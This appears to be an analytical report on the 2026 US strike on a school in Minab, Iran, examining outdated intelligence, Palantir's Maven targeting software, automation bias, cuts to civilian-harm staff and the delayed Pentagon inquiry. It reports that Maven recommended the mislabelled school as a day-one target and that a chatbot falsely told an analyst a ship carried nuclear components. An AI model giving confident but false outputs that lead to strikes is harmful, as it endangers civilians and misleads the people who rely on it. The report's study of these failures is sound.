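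The skipped step, verification before the attack, is the one that matters most for a deliberate target with an old file. The published accounts don't explain whether the alerts enforced the command's limit on the age of a target's intelligence or only advised users to look again. Commanders overrode a rule if the alerts enforced the limit, and had more discretion if the alerts were advisory, though the law of war still required them to take feasible precautions.

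CNN's sources also place responsibility higher than in the earlier disclosures, in which an analyst's note went astray in 2019 because systems were poorly connected. They describe a decision by senior officers, whose identities are unknown. A former senior defence official told the Post that a three-star commander usually approves such targets and that more sensitive ones can go higher, but the Pentagon has not named the person who approved this one.

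CNN's account warrants more caution than the March finding because it comes from one news organisation, and its sources may have had their own reasons to blame commanders instead of the intelligence agencies that kept the records. CENTCOM did not reply to The New Arab's request for comment. Democratic senators raised the report with Hegseth and pointed out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. *Schiff Joins Slotkin, Gillibrand, & Colleagues to Press Pentagon to Release Findings* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, reprints their letter, in which they treat the allegations as serious "if accurate".

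What commanders knew also affects the legal judgement. Human Rights Watch's *Iran*, a statement issued after the March disclosures, argued that the use of outdated data showed that the military had violated the laws of war by not taking all feasible precautions. A serious violation becomes a war crime if those responsible acted deliberately or recklessly. Ignoring an explicit warning is closer to recklessness than failing to notice that a file was old. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), the mission called the school "clearly identifiable" and judged that the failure to update the database went beyond negligence. The State Department said it did not consider the UN report credible.

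### A review nobody ordered and a report nobody published

The last check in the targeting process comes after the strike, and it can show commanders which of their remaining targets have the same fault as the one already hit. The US military assesses damage in three stages. The first two establish basic facts, such as whether the weapon hit the intended target. In the third, analysts, typically from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to work out what happened.

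Cohen reported on 16 July that nobody had ordered the third-stage review of the Minab strike. His three sources said such a review almost always follows a noteworthy strike. Investigators had also interviewed service members involved, but CENTCOM had restricted the results to a handful of officers. Commanders still launching strikes could have used those results to avoid further mistakes.

A US official, however, told Cohen that the separate investigation the military opened in March was meant to replace the third stage. The official said the two could not run together because the case needed a body independent of CENTCOM and of the agencies that might be at fault. One of Cohen's sources said both could have gone ahead. The official's argument for independence is reasonable, since the DIA would have been reviewing an error that began with its own data, but it does not explain why the lessons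 from the interviews had to stay with so few people.

The sources also gave a political explanation. In 2025 a third-stage review by the DIA had undermined Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. After the findings reached the press, the agency's director lost his job. A source told Cohen that senior leaders did not want a repeat. No document made public so far supports or refutes this explanation.

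The delay mattered because US forces struck about 7,500 more targets between 11 March and 8 April. By then, at least some officials knew that an old record had put a school on the target list. One of CNN's sources said that officials understood the mistake within days. Commanders may have ordered a new check of other old records, but they have not announced one.

The formal investigation was slow to produce anything public. A general from outside CENTCOM, whom the Pentagon has not named, led it and submitted findings in April. On 19 May Cooper told Congress that the inquiry was "coming to an end" and promised transparency once it was complete, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In June a person familiar with the inquiry told NBC News that CENTCOM had finished, while congressional officials feared that the administration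 would classify the results (*Pentagon investigation into Iran school strike being finalized*). The US official who spoke to Cohen attributed the delay since April to a need to look further, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

Trump's position kept changing. In June he said of the strike, "Mistakes are made; war is nasty," but on 24 June he also said, "I don't think it was us." In July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause. He said he doubted there could ever be a conclusive report, and suggested without evidence that images of American missile fragments at the school might be AI-generated.

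A draft Senate defence bill would have restricted three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget to obtain details of the strike, as Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls' School Strike* (2026) reported in June. The senators who wrote in July asked for the full report by the 20th, and Kaine asked for answers by 14 August. The Pentagon replied publicly in July that the investigation was continuing.

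The military has moved faster in the past. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul on 29 August 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and give details. The Minab case is more complicated, because the file went back more than a decade and passed through several agencies. But that explains a long investigation better than it explains why the Pentagon could not confirm whose missile it was.

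On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest. According to Crust News' summary of that story, the report had been nearly finished for months, and its findings included flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an overreliance on AI. No public version had appeared by early December.

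## March to September 2026: how critics tied the strike to the speed of targeting

The Pentagon has not explained why officers approved the strike on the school in Minab. Within two weeks, critics were pointing to the pace of the campaign. US forces had struck about 42 targets an hour on the first day, and critics doubted that anyone could properly check targets that fast. By September, witnesses were telling members of Congress that a person's approval of a strike might no longer mean human control over it.

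### March: old data, new software and a letter to Hegseth

On 11 March, the New York Times reported on the outdated data behind the school's coordinates. Newswav's *Congress calls for oversight following reports US military is using AI* quotes a video released the same day, in which Admiral Cooper said that AI tools helped leaders make decisions "faster than the enemy can react". Neither disclosure showed that the software had put the school on the target list, though it was easy to connect the outdated data with the software.

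Some analysts doubted that people could check 42 targets an hour, but the strike rate was an imperfect guide because many of the targets had been on file for years. In March, over 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth to ask whether a human had verified the school as a target. Common Dreams asked in the headline of *Question for Hegseth* (12 March 2026) whether the military had relied on AI targeting to bomb the school.

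Cooper had already said that humans would always make the final decision, so asking about verification was more useful than asking whether a person had approved the strike. A full reply would have to include who compared the file with the building, when they did it and what imagery they used. The Pentagon had still not released its findings in November, when Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) set out in *Questions for Congress* what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

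An earlier case suggests that the Pentagon may not always be able to say whether AI played a part in a strike. In February 2024, US aircraft carried out dozens of attacks on Iranian-backed militias and forces aligned with the Iraqi government in Iraq and Syria. Newswav identifies a man named Abdul-Rahman as the first known civilian killed in a series of strikes that the US acknowledged carrying out with the help of AI. Asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq that year, the department said it could not determine whether AI had been involved, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*. If the military's records don't show whether staff used AI, they probably don't show how long anyone spent checking its output either.

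An article on Just Security said that the Minab strike and reports of widespread algorithmic targeting had together alarmed Congress and the public, but that AI's contribution was not yet clear. The Lemkin Institute, which campaigns against genocide, treated AI's role as settled, though the lawmakers had asked Hegseth to explain it. Its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, War, and the New Dystopia* (2026), issued on 26 April, claimed that AI had drastically sped up the killing of civilians, "including over 150 schoolgirls in Minab". The local prosecutor's count that month was 120 pupils, most of them boys.

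### The hearing of 16 September

On the evening of 16 September, Oliverio's article for Military Times described a hearing in Washington that day. The date, place and subject match those of a hearing that the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) announced for 2 p.m. in a House office building.

The commission is a bipartisan House body that examines human rights around the world. James McGovern, a Democrat, and Chris Smith, a Republican, co-chair it. It can hold hearings and publish its findings, but it has no legislative jurisdiction, so it can't amend a bill or send one to a vote. The hearing was therefore a way to bring a concern to Congress and the press.

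Five people were on the witness list:

- Amanda Klasing, who runs government relations at Amnesty International USA
- Anna Mysyshyn, co-founder and director of the Institute for Innovative Governance
- Steven Feldstein, the former State Department official, now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank
- Deborah Brown, deputy director for technology and human rights at Human Rights Watch
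- Joe Chapa, a research fellow at the Applied Ethics Center of the University of Massachusetts Boston

The list included nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir, so the people who run the targeting process were not there to describe it.

The article's central warning, which Oliverio attributes to the witnesses as a group, is that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI helps to make. Defense News, a sister publication of her outlet, also carried the article. *Конгрессу США рассказали об опасном аспекте развития ИИ* (2026), Lenta.ru's Russian summary of that version, gives more of the reasoning. According to the summary, as AI takes a larger part in identifying targets and recommending action, people have less time to intervene, and it becomes hard to establish whether the operator meaningfully distinguished between targets before a strike. The summary says the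 article concludes that the growing problem is whether the person who decides has enough time, information and authority to make a real choice.

Those three conditions are more useful than the phrase "human in the loop" because a person can meet any two of them and still fail. An officer with enough time and full authority will approve a strike on a clinic if the file describes it as a missile store. An analyst who knows about the clinic can't stop the strike without the authority to change the record or hold the file. Officials' accounts to reporters suggest that both problems affected the Minab file. An analyst noticed the school in 2019, but that information never reached the official record. Commanders had the authority to order a new check, but reportedly passed over alerts that their intelligence was old. Publicity about the hearing focused on time, which is only one of the three conditions.

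Several of the witnesses or their organisations had set out their views in more detail elsewhere, and their demands differed. In June, Amnesty International USA quoted Klasing as saying it was "undeniable" that the Trump administration had weakened safeguards meant to protect civilians. The letter she was promoting listed AI in targeting as one of many concerns, alongside boat strikes in the Caribbean, landmine policy and air strikes in Yemen. On this view, AI adds to a problem that political leaders created. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), published on 16 June, went further and called on companies and governments to stop supplying AI for use in the "kill chain", the military's term for the steps from finding a target to striking it.

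Brown's organisation, Human Rights Watch, bases its argument on human control. *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes the group's more than a decade of work on what happens when people lose meaningful control over the use of force. Targeted News Service lists Brown's opening statement at the hearing. A commander could in principle meet a demand for meaningful control by hiring more analysts and giving them better evidence, but no improvement in their work would satisfy a demand to halt the supply of AI. Feldstein objected that leaders had come to treat speed as if it were success, an argument he developed in November.

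### A bottleneck or a formality

Behind the warning is an argument that critics have built up piece by piece since the war in Gaza. Its steps are these:

1. Software lets a force propose targets faster than before.
2. Confirming what a target is takes a person some minimum time, and software shortens this work less than it shortens the proposing.
3. The number of qualified people does not grow to match.
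4. Commanders reward speed and dislike leaving good targets on a waiting list.
5. Checks therefore either delay strikes, which makes them a bottleneck, or shrink until they are a formality.
6. An approval looks the same after a short check as after a long one, so approval stops being evidence that a person controlled the decision.

Critics have good support for the first step of their argument. Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, stated in a sworn declaration that AI had helped US forces in Iran hit 2,000 separate targets in four days. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed that the declaration is authentic. His figure covers only the strikes, and the target list may have taken much longer to prepare. But it suggests that choosing weapons and issuing orders no longer slow a large campaign much, which would leave checking targets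 as one of the slower remaining steps.

The second step is the weakest, because checking a target also involves searching for information, which software does well. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an illustrated guide made with the AI Now Institute, explains that human analysts can't process wartime data at the speed militaries demand, and so rely more on AI. This reliance helps the analyst check a target if the AI finds a recent photograph of a playground, but leaves the analyst worse off if it only produces more candidate targets.

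Part of the work resists automation. Someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough, and sometimes has to wait for a drone to fly over the site or for another agency to reply. An expert on Israel's systems told Responsible Statecraft that people may be unable to work out how an AI system reached its recommendation, so even a willing reviewer could rubber-stamp it. This is a serious problem when a system like Lavender scores a person, because the reviewer may have little to go on except the surveillance data that produced the score. It matters less for a building, because an analyst who doesn't understand why the software ranked a warehouse highly can still see that it has a sports field painted outside.

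*AI Decision Support Systems*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), raises another problem, which extra time would not solve. The software has already shaped how the decision looks by the time a person formally authorises force. An officer who receives a ranked list of 20 missile stores will probably ask which to hit first. If the list instead showed 20 buildings and when someone last confirmed each one's use, the officer might ask which are still missile stores.

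The third step describes a staffing choice. A government that can pay for thousands of missiles can also pay for analysts, although it can't train them in the week before a war. Critics add that the remaining analysts may get worse at their jobs. A second Just Security article, about Congress and civilian protection, lists "de-skilling" among the dangers, along with the automation bias seen in aircraft cockpits and laboratories. An analyst who spends years accepting the software's descriptions gets little practice writing them.

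### Why commanders want speed

American leaders' statements provide plenty of evidence for the fourth step. Hegseth told a Senate committee that AI gives an advantage in any number of areas, including "targeting cycles", according to Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026). Common Dreams reported in April that he advocates "maximum lethality" and has complained of "stupid rules of engagement". Subordinates who hear this from the defence secretary are unlikely to think that holding back 50 targets for another check will help their careers.

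There are also sound military reasons for speed. Officers often describe combat as a loop in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts, and the side that completes the loop first has an advantage. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, told CNN that AI is "exponentially increasing" the speed at which commanders will have to go through that loop. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for urgent attention to military AI but accepts that there is a serious case for it because it handles information faster than any human team can.

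This advantage is clearest against mobile targets. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles and drove their launchers away before US forces could strike them. Faster targeting would have saved lives. Planners also like to hit many fixed sites at once, before the enemy can empty them or launch the missiles stored inside. But that doesn't justify skipping a check of those sites the week before.

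Commanders also have reasons to be careful. A missile that hits a school does not weaken the enemy's navy, and it can do great political damage to the side that fired it. But that damage is uncertain, comes later and may fall on someone other than the commander, whereas a commander who delays a strike has to explain the delay that day.

### Whether those are the only two outcomes

A commander has a third option besides the bottleneck and the formality that critics present as the two possible results. Staff can check targets quickly where a mistake is unlikely and slowly where it would be terrible, and the force could still strike at close to full speed. Suppose a list has 1,000 targets, of which 900 are isolated military objects that take five minutes each and 100 are buildings near homes that take two hours each. Checking the whole list would take 275 hours of work, compared with 2,000 if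 every target took two hours.

An old label recorded with high confidence could put a school among the targets that get only a five-minute check, and rationing formal vetting carries the same risk. Staff would do better to sort targets by facts that don't depend on the label, such as how close the building is to homes and how long ago anyone last confirmed its use. If CNN's sources are right about the alerts, the military already had a reasonable basis for sorting and didn't have to choose between delaying everything and checking almost nothing.

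The argument is therefore wrong to treat this outcome as inevitable, but the outcome is likely when nobody plans for the extra work. The argument's last step, about what an approval proves, holds against almost any objection. In an example with invented numbers, ten of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and three groups of reviewers never reject a valid target.

| Reviewers | Wrong targets they reject | Targets they approve | Chance that an approved target is wrong |
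|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 8 | 992 | about 1 in 500 |
| Hurried | 1 | 999 | about 1 in 110 |
| Rubber stamp | 0 | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

Careful approval cuts the risk to a fifth of what it was, while rubber-stamping leaves it unchanged. All three groups sign nearly all the forms, so a signed form alone doesn't show which group it came from. An official's statement that a human approved every strike may well be true, but it is consistent with every row of the table.

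### Counting wrong strikes

The same reasoning gives a simple sum for the harm:

wrong strikes = targets proposed × error rate × share of errors the check misses

The Pentagon has not published either of the last two figures for Iran, so the numbers below are only meant to illustrate how the three parts interact.

| Process | Targets per day | Wrong before the check | Errors the check misses | Wrong strikes per day |
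|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, with a careful check | 100 | 2% | 20% | 0.4 |
| Fast, with the same check | 1,000 | 2% | 20% | 4 |
| Fast, with a hurried check | 1,000 | 2% | 80% | 16 |
| Fast, with better data but a hurried check | 1,000 | 0.5% | 80% | 4 |
| Fast, with better data and a careful check | 1,000 | 0.5% | 20% | 1 |

In the last row, the fast process makes a quarter as many mistakes per target as the slow one, but two and a half times as many per day.

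The higher daily figure means more harm overall if speed adds strikes, but not necessarily if it only brings them forward. If a commander has a fixed list of 13,000 targets and will eventually hit them all, the slow process takes 130 days and results in 52 mistakes. The fast process with the same check takes 13 days and also results in 52. If the hurry makes the check worse, as in the third row, the total rises to 208. When the list is fixed, a critic who objects to speed itself therefore needs some evidence that it also weakened the check.

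If the target list can grow, faster targeting can lead to more mistakes even when the check on each target is as good as before. The Israeli air force used to run out of targets in Gaza, and fast software makes it easy to continue a campaign past that point. Targets may also have been running out in Iran by the summer. O'Connor cites an Axios report that Cooper told the Pentagon and the White House in July that the list of designated targets "had been mostly exhausted". A commander in that position can stop or ask for more targets. The next few thousand candidates will probably be less important than the first ones, and the evidence for them may be weaker. The error rate would then rise along with the number of strikes.

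Speed is dangerous in one way even with a fixed list and an unchanged check. The sum above gives an average, but mistakes don't happen one by one at random, because a single database fault can affect many records. Feldstein made this point to O'Connor, warning that because machines do so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations, design flaws can easily "lead to outsized problems".

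Suppose a fault mislabels 0.5% of targets, the check catches none of the errors, and staff need three days after the first strike to discover the fault and correct the rest of the list. In that time, the force would hit one or two wrong buildings at 100 strikes a day and 15 at 1,000 a day. A slower campaign gives commanders more chance to learn from their first mistake before they repeat it. This seems a better argument against extreme speed than the complaint about minutes per target, and it would hold even if every reviewer were as careful as before.

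### What the officers reply

The witnesses accepted that a person approves targets but questioned the value of that approval. Cooper's assurance that humans will always decide what to shoot addresses a different concern, about autonomous weapons. It may reassure someone who thinks that Maven was launching missiles by itself.

Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned the coalition's air attacks in 1991, gave Task & Purpose a more careful version. He distinguishes AI "supporting the kill chain" from AI "controlling" it, and says what matters is whether commanders and operators keep appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Critics could accept that standard, but they worry that a system can pass from support to control without any change to the software or the rules, because the officer stops disagreeing with it.

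Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that Deptula also thinks a targeting system built for counter-insurgency is unlikely to be useful against an opponent such as China, given the pace and scale of such a war. He may be right, because a force that is losing ships every hour can't study each target for days. But he thereby concedes much of the critics' case. If the pace of a big war rules out the older checks, those who fight it need to say which checks will replace them.

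The most persuasive reply comes from retired General Joseph Votel, who led CENTCOM from 2016 to 2019. He recalled that his staff "didn't have the number of analysts" to process what they collected and often left "a lot of information on the floor". The old process was slow partly because staff were overwhelmed, and a slow check is not worth much if the person doing it never sees the relevant report. Votel favours using AI in selecting targets because it can go through large amounts of data much faster than people can.

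His point applies to Minab, perhaps more directly than he intended, because the 2019 note was information that went unused. Software that searched every intelligence tool for remarks about a site and showed them to the person reviewing the target might have saved the school. The critics' argument is not an objection to this kind of software.

Whether software improves the checking of targets depends on how a commander uses the time it saves. In a two-hour check, an analyst might spend 100 minutes gathering material and 20 minutes thinking about it. If software cuts the gathering to ten minutes, the analyst can do four checks in the same two hours. If the commander instead doubles the thinking time to 40 minutes, each check takes 50 minutes, and the analyst still completes more than twice as many as before. A force can therefore check targets faster and think longer about each one, provided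 it doesn't use all the saved time to do more checks.

American officials usually say the time AI saves allows for more targets or fewer staff. In *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (Global Security Review, 2026), the Army officer Matthew Fecteau, writing in a personal capacity, likewise says that work which once took weeks and a large staff now takes minutes "with fewer personnel". He doesn't mention anyone using the extra time to examine targets for longer.

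Fecteau otherwise strongly defends the process. He rejects the claim that officers approve strikes in seconds without meaningful review. He says analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review it and commanders decide, and that Army doctrine makes commanders the final authority on acceptable risk. He thinks outdated intelligence was a more likely cause of the Minab strike than AI, and says people had validated the target with satellite imagery and intelligence reviews. He describes the error as missing that the school was close to a Guard compound, but the preliminary finding was that the record labelled the school building itself as military.

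If Fecteau is right that the reviews took place, they did not reveal a school that had been there for a decade, which makes it harder to offer such reviews as reassurance. Fecteau, an officer who set out to rebut the critics, seems aware of this, and near the end he comes close to their conclusion. He writes that the greater danger is that human judgement will be compressed into groupthink, because AI recommendations can look so certain that people agree with them instead of scrutinising them. Reviewers may increasingly "validate model logic rather than independently challenge it".

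Two other retired officers gave Task & Purpose contrasting views. Ross Coffman, a former deputy commander of Army Futures Command, said that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran are trying to build weapons that detect movement and fire automatically. His remark helps explain why American officers fear being slow, but such weapons have little bearing on how long an analyst should study a fixed building. Dean Korsak, who had pressed his superiors to investigate a deadly US air strike in Syria in 2019, listed data quality, robust validation and appropriate human oversight as essential, which implies that none of them can make up for the lack of the others.

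### November: Feldstein and Lewis on unchecked assumptions

Ten weeks after the hearing, Feldstein told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review intelligence and confirm that a target is legitimate, and that "mistakes will be made" as a result. He gave no measurement of that time. More broadly, he said leaders had confused the pace and scale of strikes with victory, and had then been surprised when this proved wrong in the war with Iran. By late November the US had struck well over 13,000 targets, and Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and ships in the Strait of Hormuz.

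If striking 1,000 targets in a day had ended the war in a week, a commander could argue that the speed had saved more people than had died because of weaker checks. That argument is much harder to make about a war that was still going on nine months later. Supporters of speed therefore have to show what it achieved, although this doesn't mean that slower strikes would have worked better.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is instead that false assumptions go unchallenged. He said that in his experience these had often led to civilian deaths, and that AI that simply copies existing military tasks "can speed up that type of error". People made this kind of error in the Kabul strike of August 2021. Just Security recounts that a US drone killed an aid worker and nine other civilians after he had loaded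 water jugs into his car. The Americans following him had plenty of time, having watched him for hours, but they interpreted everything he did as the behaviour of a terrorist.

Lewis is less concerned than the human rights groups about whether a person or a machine makes the decision. He wants someone to check the decision afterwards, because a military that doesn't study the effects of operations involving AI can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. He also says that militaries rarely get features that would prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them. The companies that built a screen to match a target with an aircraft in minutes could presumably also build one that shows an officer the latest picture of the building and prompts the officer to check whether it still looks like a naval base.

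## September 2026: what the investigation reportedly found, and whether speed was the cause

Two days after the hearing, Bloomberg published the fullest account so far of what the Pentagon's investigators had learned about Minab, citing officials involved in the unreleased inquiry. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, relays their description of a chain of preventable failures: bad intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, and some CENTCOM staff's overreliance on the AI in Maven. The officials also said that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, but President Trump blamed Iran a week later.

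Reporters had known about the old data since March, but the reliance on AI was new information. In March, investigators were still examining whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, according to The New York Times (2026).

### How the school became a day-one target

The officials said staff entered the Minab site, still labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility, into Maven along with other candidates, and the software recommended it as a target for the first day. Work on the target list that had once taken hours now took minutes. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault, and Bloomberg's sources said the resulting pace left less time for additional confirmations.

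The phrase "hours to minutes" describes work on the list, not the time someone spent checking the school. A planner could assemble a list in ten minutes and then give analysts three weeks to go through it. Only the remark about confirmations bears on authentication, and it is much vaguer. Nobody has published how long anyone looked at this site, or which confirmations staff would have made with more time.

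The account deserves more weight than most of the earlier leaks because its sources took part in the inquiry, but they are anonymous, and the Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied what they said. Bloomberg's October story, as summarised by Crust News, listed the same failures, but it adds little independent support because it came from the same newsroom.

### What users expected of Maven

Some users thought Maven would flag outdated records or contradictions in the intelligence on a target, though it isn't clear why. If they saw no warning beside the Minab site, they may have concluded that Maven had checked for these problems and found none, when it had not checked for them.

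An invented example shows how much this mistake could matter. Suppose 5% of the records on a list are dangerously out of date. If the software flags 90% of those and raises no false alarms, an unflagged record has about a 1 in 190 chance of being out of date. If the software can't flag outdated records, the chance is 1 in 20. A user who wrongly believes it can will think an unflagged target is about ten times safer than it is, and may reasonably spend less time checking it.

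This is a purer case of automation bias than the laboratory ones. Maven's users seem to have relied on a function the software did not have, whereas the students Skitka tested missed events that a mostly reliable aid failed to announce. Warning Maven's users that software makes mistakes would not have helped much, because they needed to know what the software did not do.

Bloomberg's account is hard to reconcile with CNN's report in July that commanders had disregarded alerts about old intelligence. If the military's software did warn about stale records, users had good reason to expect warnings. The alerts may have appeared in the target-development platform but not in Maven, so one group dismissed them and another never saw them. The warnings may also have covered only some records, or one of the accounts may be wrong. The explanation matters for blame because a commander who dismisses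 a warning has made a choice, while a planner who sees no warning may not know that a choice is needed.

### Palantir's reply

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or any gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the information that goes into Maven.

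The reply is convincing about the data. Government agencies owned the record on the school, and a government analyst's correction failed to reach it. The claim about the software is true in a narrow sense, because if nobody had asked Maven to look for stale records, it did not malfunction by failing to find one. But software that works as specified can still mislead the people who use it, since a recommended target with no date beside it looks much like one that somebody confirmed last week.

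Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. The check was therefore technically possible, although this doesn't show that the company had a duty to provide it before the war. It is fairer to ask what Palantir's staff told users. Torpey notes that several former senior officers now work for the company and that some hold high-level clearances at CENTCOM's headquarters in Tampa, so it had people well placed to hear what users believed about the product.

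### The teams that might have looked

Bloomberg's sources also said that the Defense Department's teams responsible for considering civilian harm had shrunk by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and that CENTCOM's team had gone from ten people to one. According to the sources, nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched.

The Pentagon set up the teams under a plan it adopted in 2022, after press reports on botched air strikes in Afghanistan and Syria. According to Just Security, the plan placed staff at the regional commands to assess civilian harm and analyse the civilian environment. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, found that by February 2025 the military had mostly implemented seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly implemented the other four. That month, senior officials proposed eliminating or greatly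 reducing much of the programme. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but many of the staff had left or moved to other duties by then.

The commands had not asked for these cuts. Hegseth asked them to choose between cutting 65% of the staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, and closing the programme. Nine commanders chose the 65% cut, which preserved the most, according to a memo described by Defense One (2026). CENTCOM's leaders pressed to keep their whole team. According to a letter that Senator Luján's office (2026) published in April, the cuts removed civilian-harm specialists from the teams that develop targets. During target development, someone is supposed to check whether a building is still what its record describes.

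The figures for CENTCOM vary. The memo puts the full team at 16, not ten. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports the cut from ten to one but adds that the command refilled "a handful" of posts for the Iran campaign. A reduction from 16 to about five during the war would also fit an official's statement to The Economist that the team was down to a third of its earlier size. "Ten to one" may therefore describe the team's low point better than its size on the day of the strike.

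Admiral Cooper confirmed the cut to a Senate committee but disputed what it meant. According to the transcript in *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*, published by Senator Mark Kelly's office, he said that the nine people had moved to other roles in the command, that "dozens, if not hundreds" of people work on limiting civilian harm, and that avoiding it had become part of the culture. He has a point, since lawyers and the analysts who estimate collateral damage also protect civilians, but they usually begin with the target's recorded identity. When Kelly asked what the nine had actually done, Cooper answered only that they had helped the command move from compliance to culture.

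The department's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which supports the commands with research and training, went from 40 staff to nine during 2025. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that the center was developing an AI assistant to analyse the civilian environment at the same time. In an Army exercise, the assistant cut the time needed for an assessment by 97%, which would turn ten hours into 18 minutes. A defence official praised a related tool, built with Maven, as a "better layer of protection" for civilians. Such tools might well have spotted a school. They can do some of the work of the people who left, but somebody still has to read the assessment and be able to stop a strike because of it.

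### Four explanations

On 18 March, former military officials who spoke to Albergotti gave the first widely read defence of the software. They blamed the people who gather intelligence, study satellite photographs and build target lists over many years. The school was a fixed site on such a list, whereas the military's AI was mostly designed to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti said AI would be unlikely to make this mistake, because a program can compare far more images and documents than a person can.

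Bloomberg's later account confirms most of this. People had made the list and the label and had missed the changes. But the account does not show that AI was uninvolved. Human analysts could have supplied the error, Maven could have recommended the target because of it, and other people could have trusted the recommendation. In Albergotti's own article, Jack Shanahan, the general who first directed Project Maven, warned that people might rely too heavily on the machine's output and cut short their own review.

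Ihor Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker, distrusts automatic targeting for a different reason. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports his view that Minab exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. In the version carried by Air Force Times, he says automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets, not more", because the rest are camouflaged. His testimony is useful on drones that search for hidden vehicles, but the school in Minab had painted walls and was not camouflaged, so better recognition of camouflaged objects would not have saved it.

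A second explanation blames the institution. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, calls Minab another preventable tragedy "with an AI twist". She compares it to a 2015 US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, and the 2021 Kabul drone strike. The US government called one a "tragic incident" and the other a "tragic mistake". These cases are strong evidence that the US military can hit protected people and places without Maven's help, but weaker evidence that Maven made no difference at Minab, because a system can contribute to errors that also happen without it.

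Others think AI amplifies existing faults. On this view, Maven took a neglected record of a naval facility in Minab and put it near the front of the queue. This is close to Larry Lewis's worry about unchallenged assumptions, and Albergotti grants that automation could in the worst case "make deadly errors at scale". The theory fits Bloomberg's account well, but it would fit almost any case, since nearly all software acts on data that people gave it. Showing that Maven amplified the fault would require evidence that the school would have ranked lower, or been checked better, without it.

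That evidence is hard to find. US missiles hit at least six buildings in the Guard base next to the school, and Trump had made Iran's navy a main target. Officers with maps and spreadsheets could easily have chosen the same compound for the first day, and would have found the same wrong label on the school. A slower process might have covered fewer targets, but they would probably have included an active naval missile base. Maven therefore seems to have mattered more to how carefully people checked the site than to whether they chose it.

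In a case reported the same week, according to Torpey, a chatbot falsely told a special operations analyst that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran, and US forces nearly boarded the ship. That false claim came from the AI, whereas the one at Minab had been in a government database for about a decade. Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* likewise found that, contrary to early reports, a chatbot such as Claude had apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target.

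The remaining explanation is haste, which concerns commanders more than software. CNN's sources said that commanders approved targets based on old intelligence for the sake of expediency. This is compatible with the UN fact-finding mission's conclusion that the United States was reckless, directing the strikes while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". If this explanation is right, someone ordered the rush, even if AI made it possible.

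These explanations are more compatible than their headlines suggest. Several things had to fail together, including a wrong record and a hasty approval that didn't catch it, and each can truthfully be called a cause. Asking which change would have kept the school off the list is more useful than picking one cause.

### What would have caught the school

The table gives a judgement on each possible safeguard, based on the published accounts.

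| Safeguard | Would it have caught the school? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| More time with the same database | Probably not | Speed |
| A newer image or a map search | Very probably | Data, and someone to look |
| The analyst's note from 2019 | Almost certainly, had it reached the target record | Links between databases |
| A civilian-harm reviewer | Probably, if given access and authority | Staff |
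| An automatic block on old records | Only if it measured the right date | Software and the rules for overriding it |

More time with the same database would probably not have exposed the mistake. Staff had reviewed the site several times over the years, without a campaign to hurry them, and had not changed the label. They might also have had plenty of other material to read. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* mentions reams of intelligence for each target, some of it several years old. An extra hour with those files could have made an analyst more confident that the compound was military, because the base next door was.

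A newer image, even one several years old, would have been far better. Bloomberg reported that a commercial satellite image from 2018 already showed playground markings and rows marked out for school assembly, and that the school appeared on Google Maps. Human sources in southern Iran were scarce, but none were needed to find out that children went there.

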